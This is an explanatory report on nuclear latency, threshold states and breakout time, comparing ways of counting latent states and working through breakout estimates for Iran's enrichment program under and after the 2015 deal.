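# Nuclear latency, threshold states and breakout time as measures of how fast a follower could catch up

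## What nuclear latency and breakout time mean

Nuclear latency is a state's capacity to build a nuclear weapon if it decided to. Dozens of countries run reactors, train nuclear engineers or handle uranium for electricity, medicine and research, and some of the same equipment and skills would serve a weapons program. Governments and scholars therefore try to estimate how far a country without the bomb is from having one. Breakout time, the estimate that gets the most attention, is how long the country would need to produce enough material for one weapon. Members of the US Congress used it as a key test of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020).

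In *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (2010) asked how quickly a government could develop a nuclear weapon if it chose to, starting from the expertise and technology it already has. Diplomats dealing with Iran needed an answer. So does anyone asking whether new power reactors bring their owners closer to a bomb, or whether a world that had abolished nuclear weapons would be stable, which would depend largely on whether states could rearm in five days or five years.

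### Bomb material

Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. In practice that means highly enriched uranium (HEU) or plutonium. Producing this material is arguably the hardest and most expensive step in making a bomb.

Natural uranium is only about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the fissile isotope. Enrichment raises that share, usually by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Friess, Kütt and colleagues give the usual thresholds in *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2023*. Power reactors typically use uranium enriched to 3–5 percent. Uranium enriched to 20 percent or more is highly enriched uranium (HEU), and specialists generally consider 20 percent the lowest practicable level for a weapon. Weapon-grade uranium is usually above 90 percent. Analysts measure enrichment work in separative work units (SWU) and a plant's capacity in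 SWU per year. Centrifuges can make both reactor fuel and HEU, so a plant built for civilian fuel could also produce material for weapons.

Reactors produce plutonium when some of the uranium-238 in their fuel absorbs neutrons. The plutonium stays in the spent fuel until it is chemically separated, a process called reprocessing. A country with reactors but no reprocessing plant has plutonium on its territory but no ready way to use it.

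The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which it cannot rule out that a bomb could be made. This is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (HEU), or 8 kg of plutonium. The figures allow for losses in processing, and the agency warns against confusing them with critical masses, the smallest amounts that can sustain a chain reaction. Most published estimates treat one significant quantity as one weapon, although experienced nuclear powers have built weapons with less. It is worth checking which figure an analyst used, because they vary. The Arms Control Association's 2020 brief gives 4 kg for plutonium and attributes it to the IAEA, which would halve the material a plutonium program needs.

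### The treaty and the inspectors

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognizes five nuclear-weapon states. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and in return keep a right to peaceful nuclear energy. The treaty does not ban enrichment or reprocessing, so a member can become latent without breaking it (Whitlark and Mehta, *Hedging Our Bets*, 2019). Germany, the Netherlands and Brazil all enrich uranium under international inspection, and RSIS's *Nuclear Latency is Not Nuclear Proliferation* (2026) lists them among latent states with no intention of building a bomb. A member may leave the treaty on ninety days' notice.

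Members without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA safeguards. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state declares all of its nuclear material of certain types and the related facilities, and inspectors check the declaration with visits, measurements, seals and surveillance. An optional "additional protocol" gives the agency more information and wider access. If a state has both in force, the IAEA can conclude that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful use. Without the protocol, its conclusions mostly cover only the material the state has declared.

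Inspectors cannot physically stop a government from taking its own uranium. What they can do is notice in time, and for that they need some idea of how long "in time" is. The IAEA plans with "conversion times", the time needed to turn a given material into the metal parts of a bomb:

| Starting material | Conversion time |
| --- | --- |
| Plutonium or HEU metal | 7–10 days |
| Pure compounds of plutonium or HEU, such as oxides | 1–3 weeks |
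| Plutonium or HEU in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months |
| Uranium below 20 percent uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

These short conversion times leave out transport and final assembly. They also assume that the state already has every plant it needs, has tested its processes, and has built and tested all the non-nuclear components. Few states would meet those conditions on the day they decided to build a bomb, so conversion times are cautious planning figures for inspectors and poor forecasts.

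### Latency, threshold states and two different clocks

Researchers measure latency in several ways. Whitlark and Mehta use a binary measure, counting a state as latent if it has a working enrichment or reprocessing capability. Others add up points for industrial and scientific assets. Sagan wants to measure latency in time, but he doubts that any general measure will work, because states starting from the same technical level are likely to take different lengths of time to build a weapon. Christopher Ford (2024), in *Nuclear "Latency" and its Discontents*, thinks latency is real but calls the concept "somewhat slippery".

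A threshold state is a state without nuclear weapons that observers believe could build one quickly. Levite and Dalton (2026), in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, define "quickly" as building at least one explosive device within roughly three to six months of deciding to do so. They concede that the field has no agreed definition, and politicians use other tests. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, called Iran a threshold state because it was enriching uranium to 60 percent, a test that covers only the material and not the rest of the weapon.

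Levite and Dalton also use "latency" more narrowly than most. They apply it only to capacity that a state has accumulated without intending to create a weapons option, and they place such states more than two years from a bomb. They call it hedging when a state deliberately keeps the option open. That distinction matters for policy, but Sagan's wider sense is easier to use in estimates because an analyst can measure a country's plants without first having to determine its government's intentions.

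Breakout means openly racing to produce fissile material in declared plants, the ones inspectors know about. Breakout time is how long the state would take to produce enough material for one weapon. It excludes weaponization, the work of turning that material into a bomb. The time to a weapon runs from the decision to build one to a finished device.

US estimates for Iran in 2022, collected in the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), show how far apart the two can be. That March a State Department official put Iran's breakout time at as little as one week. Iran could have been so quick because it already held uranium enriched to 60 percent, and the remaining step to about 90 percent takes relatively little effort. In April another statement from the department put weaponization at about a year. If Iran had started both jobs on the same day, the timeline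 would have looked like this:

| Time since the decision | Bomb material | Weaponization |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Day 0 | Iran starts enriching its stockpile further | Iran starts on the gaps in its knowledge |
| About 1 week | Enough for one weapon: **breakout time ends** | Nearly all of the work remains |
| About 1 year | Ready and waiting | Device ready for a test explosion: **time to a weapon ends** |

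(Those estimates describe the program as it then was. US and Israeli airstrikes hit Iran in June 2025 and again from February 2026, the IAEA withdrew its inspectors after the first round, and the current timeline is unclear.)

The time a state needs to build a weapon depends on both its breakout time and the time weaponization takes. If the two run fully in parallel, the total is whichever is longer. If weaponization waits until the material is ready, the total is their sum. Under the limits of the 2015 deal, Iran's breakout time was at least a year, and US intelligence estimated that weaponization would also take a year. Iran was therefore about one year from a weapon if it did both in parallel, or two years if it did them in sequence. By 2022 breakout time had fallen roughly fiftyfold, to a week, while weaponization would still take about a year. The time to a weapon was then still about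 a year on the parallel assumption, and a year and a week on the sequential one. The real figure should lie somewhere between the two, since a state can do much of the weapon work early but cannot shape a metal core from material it does not yet have.

The weaponization figure is the less certain of the two. In March 2023 General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, testified that Iran would need "several months" to produce a weapon, but did not explain his assumptions. CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* reports a US intelligence estimate of one to two weeks for the uranium and at least three months for a deliverable weapon. Estimates can depend as much on the endpoint as on the technology, since the endpoint could be a crude device, a warhead small enough for a missile or a usable arsenal. Published estimates for Japan range from six months to five years, partly because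 they are for different endpoints.

Negotiators talk about breakout time largely because they can calculate it. Inspectors count centrifuges and weigh uranium in declared plants, whereas a state can do weapon work in places that are much easier to hide. A State Department official described breakout to the Congressional Research Service as "a useful metric to help quantify" American negotiating goals, a modest claim that is probably right. Breakout time leaves out secret plants as well as weaponization.

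### Know-how is not speed

Sagan found that writers on latency often confuse it with what he calls nuclear self-sufficiency, which is a state's ability to build a weapon eventually without foreign help or materials. Latency is how soon the state could have a weapon, starting from its current position. A large industrial economy with uranium deposits and steelworks but no enrichment or reprocessing plant might be largely self-sufficient and still be many years from a bomb. A poorer country with a stock of separated plutonium might be much closer, even if it had to import half its equipment.

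Self-sufficiency is also a weak guide because every nuclear-armed state had some outside help, as Sagan notes, drawing on work by Itty Abraham. The United States and the Soviet Union benefited variously from German scientists, scientists from allied countries and spies.

The time a state would need to build a bomb depends mostly on whether it has fissile material and the plants to make it. In a 1977 study that Sagan reviews, a team led by the strategist Albert Wohlstetter estimated that states with access to fissile material could have a bomb within one year. States whose only such material was in a reactor and its spent fuel would need four years, and states with no nuclear infrastructure would need six or more. The team called these figures rough approximations, and Sagan thinks the six-year figure is too low.

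People lost sight of this when they repeated a remark by Mohamed ElBaradei, then director general of the IAEA. On September 20, 2004 he told the agency's General Conference that, by some estimates, 40 countries or more had "the know-how to produce nuclear weapons". He added in the same sentence that, "if they have the required fissile material", the world was relying mainly on their good intentions. The full text of the speech (IAEA, 2004) leaves little doubt that he was talking about knowledge, because he had just observed that the technical barriers to enriching uranium and designing weapons had eroded. He named no countries and gave no timescale.

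By the next day, the Seattle Times' *U.N. official says 40 nations capable of making nukes* (2004) had dropped the condition. It quoted ElBaradei on the know-how, ended the quotation there, and resumed at "We are relying primarily on the continued good intentions of these countries". Sagan traced later versions of the remark. In 2005 Greenpeace cited ElBaradei for the claim that 35 to 40 countries could build atomic weapons "in several months". In 2007 the Austrian government, in a statement to an NPT meeting, changed know-how to "technical capability". Several writers also misreported a 2006 comment in which ElBaradei urged international control of enrichment and reprocessing to avoid a future with another 20 or 30 states able to build weapons in a very short time. They wrote that those states already existed.

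ElBaradei called the margin of security "thin, and worrisome", and he had a point, because a country that knows how to build a weapon has one fewer obstacle. But if it has no fissile material, it still has to build a plant or get the material from someone else. On Wohlstetter's figures, that increases the time needed from one year to four or more.

### Can it, how fast, and will it?

Whether a state can build a nuclear weapon, how fast it could build one and whether it will are separate questions that need different evidence. Facilities, materials and expertise help show whether it can. Estimates of speed combine a calculation from stockpiles and plant capacity with a judgment about how long the weapon work would take. Whether the state will build a weapon is a political question that technical measures don't help answer. When the IAEA maps the routes by which a state could acquire bomb material,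 it explicitly does not judge whether the state intends to take one.

Breakout time does not show whether a country is building a weapon, and Iran in the spring of 2025 is the clearest example. In May the US Defense Intelligence Agency judged that Iran would need "probably less than one week" to make enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon. A public US intelligence assessment the same year stated that Iran "is not building a nuclear weapon" and that its supreme leader had not reauthorized the weapons program he suspended in 2003.

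Technical supply and political demand do affect each other, though, and Sagan criticizes the habit of studying them separately. A government that badly wants a bomb will spend more and work faster. When a weapon is already close, officials who favor one can also argue that getting it would be easy, and a leader who wants it is more likely to finish before losing office.

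## Deciding which states count as latent

Analysts have to decide which states to include before they can estimate how fast a state could build a bomb. *Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) collected earlier counts, which range from 5 states to 69. Much of the gap arises because some analysts looked for the industry and engineers that a weapons program would need, while others looked for plants that can make fissile material.

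### Counting industries

The political scientist Stephen Meyer made a pioneering attempt to identify latent states in *The Dynamics of Nuclear Proliferation* (1984). He picked ten resources that a country would need to build a weapon by itself, from uranium deposits to explosives specialists. He had no direct data on the number or quality of a country's specialists, so he used stand-ins. He assumed that a country had nuclear engineers if it had run a research reactor for three years, and people who understood explosives and electronics if it manufactured cars. On this basis, he found that 34 states had a latent capability in 1982.

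Richard Stoll later extended Meyer's data to 1992 and counted 48 states. Ten years of industrial growth could explain some of the increase, but Stoll also dropped Meyer's requirement of known uranium deposits for all years after 1970. He thought any country could easily buy uranium on the world market (McKinney 2019, *Reactive Latency*). Even if a country could buy natural uranium, it would still have to enrich it or produce plutonium from it to make a bomb, and neither Meyer nor Stoll checked whether a state had an enrichment or reprocessing plant.

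Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke revised the list again in 2007. They dropped three indicators that they thought too common to separate one state from another, and they brought uranium back in a weaker form. Sagan set the definitions side by side:

| Resource | Evidence that Meyer and Stoll accepted | Evidence that Jo and Gartzke accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mining | Some share of the labor force in mining | Dropped |
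| Uranium | Known deposits (Meyer); assumed for every state after 1970 (Stoll) | Known deposits, or uranium the state already has |
| Metallurgists | Crude steel production | Crude steel or aluminum production |
| Steel | Crude steel production | Dropped |
| Construction workers | Steel and cement production | Dropped |
| Chemical engineers | Nitric or sulfuric acid production | Same |
| Nitric acid capacity | Nitric acid production, or sulfuric acid and nitrogen fertilizer | Same |
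| Electricity | 200 megawatts of installed capacity | The same, or an equivalent amount of energy |
| Nuclear engineers | Three years of running a research reactor | Same |
| Explosives and electronics specialists | Car manufacture, or car assembly plus radio or TV manufacture | Car manufacture or assembly, plus radio or TV manufacture |

Stoll treated each of his ten indicators as necessary, so a state that lacked any one of them did not count as latent. Jo and Gartzke instead added up their seven indicators, and a state with all seven has "full" latency. The number of latent states under their index depends on the minimum score the analyst chooses.

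### Sagan's test

Sagan checked these indexes against countries whose nuclear history he knew, and they performed badly. North Korea had removed fuel rods containing plutonium from its Yongbyon reactor in 1989, 1990 and 1991, but Stoll's data for 1992 showed it as incapable of building a nuclear weapon, with no nitric acid capacity, chemical engineers, or explosives and electronics specialists. Jo and Gartzke's data had much the same gaps for 2001. North Korea had separated plutonium by then, and it tested a weapon five years later. If it could do without these resources, at least as Stoll measured them, they weren't necessary for building a weapon.

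Trinidad and Tobago, which had no uranium and had never run a research reactor, scored higher on latency than North Korea in 2001. South Africa fell short of full latency, although it had built six nuclear weapons in the 1980s and still held 450 to 600 kg of highly enriched uranium under inspection in 2002. Egypt, which had two research reactors, scored higher than South Africa.

The index also overrated some states. Colombia, Peru, Thailand and Venezuela all got the top score for 2001. Fuhrmann and Tkach point out that these countries had research reactors but no nuclear power plants and no means of making fissile material.

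A high score reflects something about a country's industry, and Sagan grants that such measures may help to estimate self-sufficiency. But he objects to using them to measure how quickly a country could build a nuclear weapon.

The mistake has consequences for policy. Jacques Hymans accepted Stoll's count, saw a "yawning gap" between the number of states that could build the bomb and the number that had, and argued that controls on the supply of nuclear technology were losing their value. Jo and Gartzke concluded that enthusiasm for the NPT appeared "misplaced", partly because they thought the spread of technology was overwhelming the treaty. But they measured the spread of nuclear knowledge as the logarithm of the number of years since 1938, which rises every year even if no state learns anything new. Sagan replies convincingly that if most of the 48 states have no way to make fissile material,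 their number is not evidence that controls on enrichment and reprocessing have failed.

### Counting plants

Fuhrmann and Tkach followed Sagan's advice and counted enrichment and reprocessing plants directly. Their Nuclear Latency dataset lists 241 of these plants from 1939 to 2012. They classify a state as latent if it has at least one operating plant of any size.

They started with the 69 countries that had built a research reactor, reasoning that a country without one was very unlikely to have built anything more advanced. For each country they searched trade journals, IAEA records and other open sources. They listed a plant only if at least two independent sources confirmed it, and they usually had five or more. They ruled a country out if at least five sources indicated that it had never pursued such a plant. That left 31 countries, 10 of which went on to build nuclear weapons.

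The figure of 31 countries is a running total for more than seventy years, and it includes the United States and Russia as well as countries that closed their plants long ago. In the peak year, 1987, only 22 countries were operating plants, 99 in all. Some of those countries already had the bomb.

Fuhrmann and Tkach's search would have missed any plant in a country without a research reactor, though they think such a case exceedingly unlikely. They are more worried about plants that governments have kept secret.

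Counting plants is also a crude way to measure capacity, because a state with six recorded plants may be able to make less material than a state with one. If a country used two enrichment methods at one site, Fuhrmann and Tkach recorded two plants, as they did for Oak Ridge in the United States. When Iran moved its enrichment from the Kalaye Electric Company in Tehran to Natanz, they recorded the new site as another plant.

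Counting laboratory plants is the most debatable part of the rule. Fuhrmann and Tkach sort plants by the IAEA's three sizes. Laboratory plants test whether a process works, pilot plants are the forerunners of industrial ones, and commercial plants run at industrial scale. Laboratory plants make up 40 percent of the dataset, the largest share of the three. Yugoslavia had a small reprocessing facility at Vinca, near Belgrade, by 1966. Fuhrmann and Tkach acknowledge that some analysts might not call the country latent, because the facility could produce only small amounts of plutonium. They suggest that analysts who take this view exclude states with only laboratory plants.

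There is a case for counting states with only small plants as latent. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* opens with a warning from March 1977, when General Ivan Kukoč, a senior Yugoslav commander, said his country would arm itself with nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it. The plant at Vinca was small, but Kukoč was willing to base a threat on what Yugoslavia had.

A lot also depends on whether a plant is running. An updated release of the data, *nl_1.2_df*, has 253 plants, and three countries in it show the problem for the year 2001:

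| Country | Plants in the data | Latent in 2001? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Algeria | One laboratory reprocessing plant, running since 1992 | Yes |
| Argentina | Laboratory reprocessing plant, 1968–1973; pilot reprocessing plant with no recorded start; pilot enrichment plant, 1987–1994; second pilot enrichment plant, begun in 2000 but with no recorded start | No |
| Australia | Laboratory centrifuge plant, 1972–1983; laboratory laser enrichment plant, 1992–2007 | Yes |

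Argentina drops out because it had nothing running that year, although it had enriched uranium at pilot scale until seven years earlier. Its engineers presumably hadn't forgotten how. In a 2010 study that required large-scale plants, Paul Nelson and a colleague named Sprecher found only five non-nuclear-weapon states that qualified, and Argentina was one of them. (The others were Brazil, Canada, Japan and the Netherlands.)

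The rule also ignores stocks of material. The only Belgian plant in the data, a pilot reprocessing plant at Mol, closed in 1974, so Belgium does not count as latent in 1977 under the operating-plant test. Yet that year Wohlstetter's team put Belgium among the nine states in its fastest group, those with full access to fissile material.

### Estimating a hidden trait

In *Introducing ν-CLEAR*, Smith and Spaniel (2020) objected that earlier indexes treated every indicator as equally informative and ignored measurement error. In Jo and Gartzke's index, for example, a car industry counts as much as three years of running a reactor. Smith and Spaniel instead assumed that each state has a level of "nuclear proficiency" that can't be observed directly, and estimated it statistically from what the state has and does.

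Their dataset, published as *v_clear_df*, starts in 1938 and has 8,086 rows, each for one country in one year. Each row has 16 yes-or-no indicators. Seven correspond to Jo and Gartzke's. The other nine cover two types of reactor, reprocessing, enrichment, nuclear tests, submarines, and whether the state was exploring, pursuing or already holding nuclear weapons.

The method, item response theory, is familiar from exam scoring. An examiner learns more about a student from some questions than from others, and a good scoring system takes that into account. In a standard model of this kind, the probability that state *i* has indicator *j* is

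P = 1 / (1 + exp(−b<sub>j</sub>(θ<sub>i</sub> − a<sub>j</sub>)))

Here θ is the state's hidden proficiency, *a* is how difficult the indicator is to achieve, and *b* is how sharply it separates proficient states from the rest.

As an invented example, suppose a state's proficiency is equally likely to be 0 or 1 before an analyst looks for an indicator with a difficulty of 0.5 and a *b* of 4. A state at 0 would have a 12 percent chance of having the indicator and a state at 1 an 88 percent chance, so finding it would multiply the odds of the higher level by about seven. If *b* were only 0.5, the chances would be 44 and 56 percent, and finding the indicator would multiply the odds by about 1.3, though a simple index would add one point in either case.

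The model estimates the difficulties, weights and proficiencies together from the whole table, since none of them are known beforehand. It produces a best guess and a range for each state's proficiency. If two states' ranges overlap heavily, an analyst has no good reason to rank one above the other. Researchers can also carry this uncertainty into later calculations, as Smith and Spaniel did when they revisited existing results with their measure.

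This fixes the equal weights and the false precision, but Martinec notes in the slides *Almost Nuclear* that the model does not explicitly allow for dependence among activities. Martinec also reports that reprocessing is one of the noisier indicators, along with power plants and early exploration of weapons. Reprocessing may be noisy because a yes-or-no indicator puts a laboratory and an industrial plant in the same category. If the finding is right, it weakens the case for treating a single reprocessing plant as proof of latency.

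ν-CLEAR also mixes capacity with intent, because three of its indicators record whether a state was exploring, pursuing or holding weapons. A researcher who used it to explain why states start weapons programs would partly be explaining the programs by themselves.

### Three countries under each scheme

The schemes give different results for North Korea, South Africa, and Trinidad and Tobago. The table applies the industrial rules to the gaps that Sagan found in the 2001 data. The Fuhrmann and Tkach row gives each country's place on their list for the whole period to 2012.

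| Scheme | North Korea | South Africa | Trinidad and Tobago |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meyer's indicators, all ten required | Not latent | Not latent | Not latent |
| Stoll's indicators, all ten required | Not latent | Not latent | Not latent |
| Jo and Gartzke's score | 4 out of 7 | 5 out of 7 | 5 out of 7 |
| Fuhrmann and Tkach's list | Latent | Latent | Not latent |
| Evidence beyond industry that ν-CLEAR can use | Reprocessing and a weapons program | Enrichment and finished weapons, in the years it had them | None |

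None of the three countries counts as latent under either Meyer's or Stoll's rules, even though two of them built bombs. Jo and Gartzke's index gives South Africa the same score as Trinidad and Tobago. Only the plant count separates the two countries that built bombs from the one that had no significant nuclear program.

One problem with Jo and Gartzke's scores is double counting. Their evidence for chemical engineers and for nitric acid capacity both comes from acid production, so a state with one weak industry can lose two of the seven points, as North Korea and South Africa did. Merging the two indicators would give South Africa 5 out of 6, and North Korea and Trinidad and Tobago 4 each. That is an improvement, but it still leaves North Korea level with Trinidad and Tobago, which had never run a reactor. ν-CLEAR keeps the two indicators separate, so the dependence that Martinec mentions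 could matter here too, although the evidence on reprocessing and weapons should help offset it.

### Updates since 2012

Fuhrmann (2024), in *Influence Without Arms*, revisits the data with a team that included nuclear engineers and counts 33 countries and about 250 sites. The book's distinction between partial and full latency, which Lodgaard sets out in a review, is more useful than the new count. A state with partial latency can make only gram quantities of fissile material in a laboratory, while a state with full latency can make enough for at least one bomb. Thirteen countries went no further than partial latency, ten reached full latency without building weapons, and ten built them.

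More than half of the 23 countries that had some capacity but never built a bomb could make only grams of material. This answers most of the complaint about Yugoslavia. It also leaves only ten unarmed states that ever had a serious production capacity, whereas Stoll counted 48 capable states in 1992 alone.

The book's data stop in 2012, so anyone who wants a current list has to update it, starting with how much of Iran's plants survived the strikes of 2025 and 2026. Fuhrmann (2026), in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, still uses the same basic test, which is whether a state has the means to make fissile material, and names Germany, the Netherlands and Japan among the states that do.

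### Matching the measure to the question

How much capacity a state needs to count as latent depends on the research question. Mattiacci, Mehta and Whitlark, in *Atomic Ambiguity*, studied how the United States treats states with latent capacity, and found that it made more cooperative overtures to those with openly acknowledged laboratory plants. Excluding laboratory plants as too small to matter would have removed the cases that produced this finding. Counting states with small plants makes sense in studies of diplomacy, because governments react to those plants.

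McKinney tested whether states become latent when their neighbors do, separately for neighbors with laboratory, pilot and commercial plants. Only a neighbor's commercial plant had a positive and nearly significant association with a state becoming latent. This is weak evidence that latency spreads between neighbors, but it shows that a researcher who picked one threshold in advance could have reached a different answer.

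The industrial indexes are still a reasonable way to judge which countries could support a weapons program over the long run, as long as nobody uses the scores to estimate when a country could build a weapon. ν-CLEAR suits statistical comparisons across many countries and years that need a graded measure and a realistic margin of error. Researchers studying why states seek weapons should remove the weapons indicators from ν-CLEAR before using it.

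Estimating breakout time requires a stricter list of states. The best starting point is an updated version of Fuhrmann's category of full latency, plus any state that has closed its plants but kept enough HEU or separated plutonium for a bomb. Yugoslavia's laboratory would not qualify it for this list, but South Africa's HEU stock alone would be enough to include it in 2002.

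## Calculating how soon a state could have enough bomb material

For a state that enriches uranium, breakout time comes from a short calculation:

**breakout time = (separative work still needed for one significant quantity ÷ separative work the plants can do in a year) + set-up time**

The work still needed depends on the uranium the state already has. Yearly capacity is the number of centrifuges multiplied by the output of each. Set-up time covers anything the state must do before its plants can make weapon-grade uranium at full rate, such as bringing machines out of storage.

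In the Washington Institute's March 2015 fact sheet *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, estimated that making one significant quantity of weapon-grade uranium from natural uranium takes about 5,000 SWU. He put the average output of Iran's first-generation centrifuge, the IR-1, at 0.75 to 1 SWU a year. At the higher figure, the roughly 9,000 machines Iran was running would have needed 5,000/9,000 of a year, or between six and seven months. But Iran also had several tons of uranium enriched to 3.5 percent, and Heinonen estimated that feeding it into the same machines would cut the time to three months.

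### Why enriched stock shortens the time so much

A plant that has enriched uranium to 60 percent has done nearly all of the work needed to reach 90 percent, even though 60 is only two-thirds of 90. Enrichment removes uranium-238, and most of those atoms are removed early. A thousand atoms of natural uranium include about seven of uranium-235. The table shows how many atoms would remain at each level if a plant kept all seven, and roughly how much of the work to weapon grade it would have done.

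| Enrichment level | Atoms remaining | Share of the work done |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 percent (natural) | 1,000 | None |
| 5 percent | 140 | 71 percent |
| 20 percent | 35 | About 90 percent |
| 60 percent | 12 | 97 percent |
| 90 percent | 8 | All, or nearly all |

The figures for 5 and 60 percent come from physicist John Holdren's *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, which uses 93 percent enrichment as the endpoint. Producing a kilogram of uranium at that level takes 202 SWU starting from natural uranium, but only 58 SWU starting from 5 percent reactor fuel. The figure for 20 percent comes from the Arms Control Association.

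Goldston (2026), in *Iran's Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium*, puts 60 percent uranium even closer to weapons grade. Iran had used about 55,330 SWU to produce its stock at that level, and another 564 SWU would bring all of it to 90 percent, so 99 percent of the enrichment work was done. Goldston uses a slightly lower final enrichment level than Holdren, and presumably also assumes that the plant leaves more uranium-235 in its waste.

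### The 2015 deal as a worked example

The deal between Iran and six world powers, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, limited Iran's centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium. The Belfer Center's *The Iran Nuclear Deal*, a Harvard guide written before the limits took effect, compares them with Iran's program in November 2013, when Iran had 18,472 IR-1 centrifuges and about 1,000 of a better model, the IR-2. The deal limited Iran to 6,104 IR-1s for ten years, of which 5,060 could enrich uranium. Iran also had to reduce its stock of low-enriched uranium gas from more than 7,000 kg to 300 kg and enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, whereas it had previously enriched some to nearly 20 percent. The limits on stock and enrichment level were to last 15 years.

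The 2015 nuclear deal restricted Iran's plutonium even more tightly than its uranium. Iran's unfinished reactor at Arak could have produced six to eight kilograms of plutonium a year, and a redesign would have cut that to just over one. Iran also agreed to send the spent fuel abroad and to build no reprocessing plant for 15 years. Uranium was therefore the faster route to bomb material, and the breakout estimates are based on it.

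With 5,060 machines at 1 SWU a year each, the time needed is 5,000 ÷ 5,060, or 0.99 of a year. That matches the official figure of about 12 months, but partly by luck, because this simple calculation omits some factors that would shorten the time and others that would lengthen it. Iran could have started with its 300 kg of low-enriched uranium, which would have saved some time, although it was far too little for a weapon and the rest would have had to come from natural uranium. In Heinonen's example of 6,500 machines, a 500 kg stock cut the time from about nine months to between seven and eight. The calculation also leaves out set-up time and assumes that every machine works at the top of its observed range. Correcting for either would make the answer longer.

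The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Breakout time |
| --- | --- |
| None (5,000 SWU of work, 5,060 machines, 1 SWU a year each) | 11.9 months |
| Each machine does only 0.75 SWU a year | 15.8 months |
| Iran runs all 6,104 installed machines | 9.8 months |
| Wasted material adds a fifth to the work | 14.2 months |
| Set-up takes a month | 12.9 months |
| Iran starts with enough 5 percent uranium for one weapon | 3.4 months |
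| Iran starts with enough 20 percent uranium for one weapon | 1.2 months |
| Iran starts with enough 60 percent uranium for one weapon | 11 days |

The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* gets nearly the same results for a given number of centrifuges: one year with 5,060, ten months with 6,104 and 6.8 months with 9,000.

Most of these changes alter breakout time by a few months, but the enrichment level of the starting stock can cut it from a year to days. A state that relied only on adding centrifuges to shorten breakout time would need an enormous number of them. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* calculated that, with the stock held at 300 kg, a breakout in four weeks would take 13 times the enrichment capacity the deal allowed. The cap on enrichment level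 probably did more to hold breakout time at a year than the cut in centrifuges, though the centrifuge cut got more attention.

Critics of the one-year figure mostly questioned its assumptions about what Iran would do once it had decided to break the deal. For example, Iran would have had no reason to leave its better centrifuges in storage. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016) estimated that reinstalling the IR-2 machines would cut the time to seven months, and called this a likely move. The Belfer Center reports that other outside experts similarly thought Iran could save a few months or more by improving its machines or building up more uranium than the deal allowed. But it also points out that Iran had never made weapon-grade uranium and could not be sure that the process would go smoothly.

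The output of Iran's IR-1 centrifuges was better known than that of its advanced machines. The United States had a set of IR-1s for testing assumptions about their output, according to a 2015 New York Times report that the Arms Control Association cites. The advanced machines had no comparable public record, so breakout estimates became less certain as Iran installed more of them.

### Why the target was one year

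When the talks began, Iran's breakout time was weeks or a few months. American negotiators had instructions to raise it to one year and keep it there for a decade or more, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020). Setting a target for the time rather than the number of centrifuges gave them room to bargain, because fewer centrifuges could offset a larger stock of enriched uranium, or the reverse.

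The United States first proposed a limit of 1,500 IR-1 centrifuges, according to *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015), a critical commentary from the think tank FPRI. By February 2015, press reports suggested that it would accept between 4,000 and 6,500. The final deal cut Iran's stock of enriched uranium, which was one way to keep a nominal breakout time of a year with that many centrifuges.

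According to the Congressional Research Service, Jon Wolfsthal, who worked on the National Security Council under President Obama, wrote that the year was meant to allow enough time "to generate an international response to any Iranian move to build weapons". Heinonen's Washington Institute fact sheet splits the year into the time needed to detect a violation and the time needed to act on it. If Iran did not try to hide a violation, inspectors would notice within about two weeks, and the IAEA's board would need another week or two to take formal action. If Iran did try to hide it, laboratory tests of samples could take three months or more, leaving at most nine months of the year. Heinonen thought both periods were hard to estimate, since diplomatic wrangling alone could take several months. One year therefore looks like a reasonable round number rather than the result of a precise calculation.

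The breakout timeline was also easy to explain to the public. In 2021 a State Department official told the Congressional Research Service that it had been "helpful in explaining the deal and selling it politically" and had become "an important political yardstick". Opponents used it too, complaining that the deal achieved "only" 12 months, and only for its first decade.

The complaint about the first decade had some merit. Under the deal, the limits on Iran's enrichment capacity were due to start expiring in January 2026. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* said that limits on advanced machines would keep overall capacity the same in years 11 to 13. But Iran's confidential plan for those years, which the Associated Press obtained in July 2016, showed capacity growing from the start of year 11. By the end of year 13, Iran could have had about 12,500 SWU a year,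 roughly two and a half times the earlier limit. Dividing 5,000 SWU by that capacity gives a breakout time of just under five months. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated four months, after estimating six the year before. In the Belfer Center's guide, some contributors expected a breakout time of two to three months in year 15 and others expected a few weeks, depending on how well the advanced centrifuges worked.

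### From a year to a week

None of those later forecasts came true, because the deal broke down first. President Trump announced the American withdrawal in May 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. The estimates since 2013 are as follows:

| Date | Estimated breakout time | Iran's program at the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2013, before the interim deal | 1–3 months | Over 7,000 kg of low-enriched uranium gas, and nearly 200 kg at 20 percent |
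| 2016 to early 2019 | About 12 months | Within the deal's limits |
| June 2020 | 3–6 months | 1,088 kg of low-enriched uranium; several hundred advanced machines |
| December 2020 | 3–4 months | Further past the limits |
| March 2022 | "As little as one week" | Stock at 60 percent |
| May 2025 | "Probably less than one week" | Over 400 kg at 60 percent by June |

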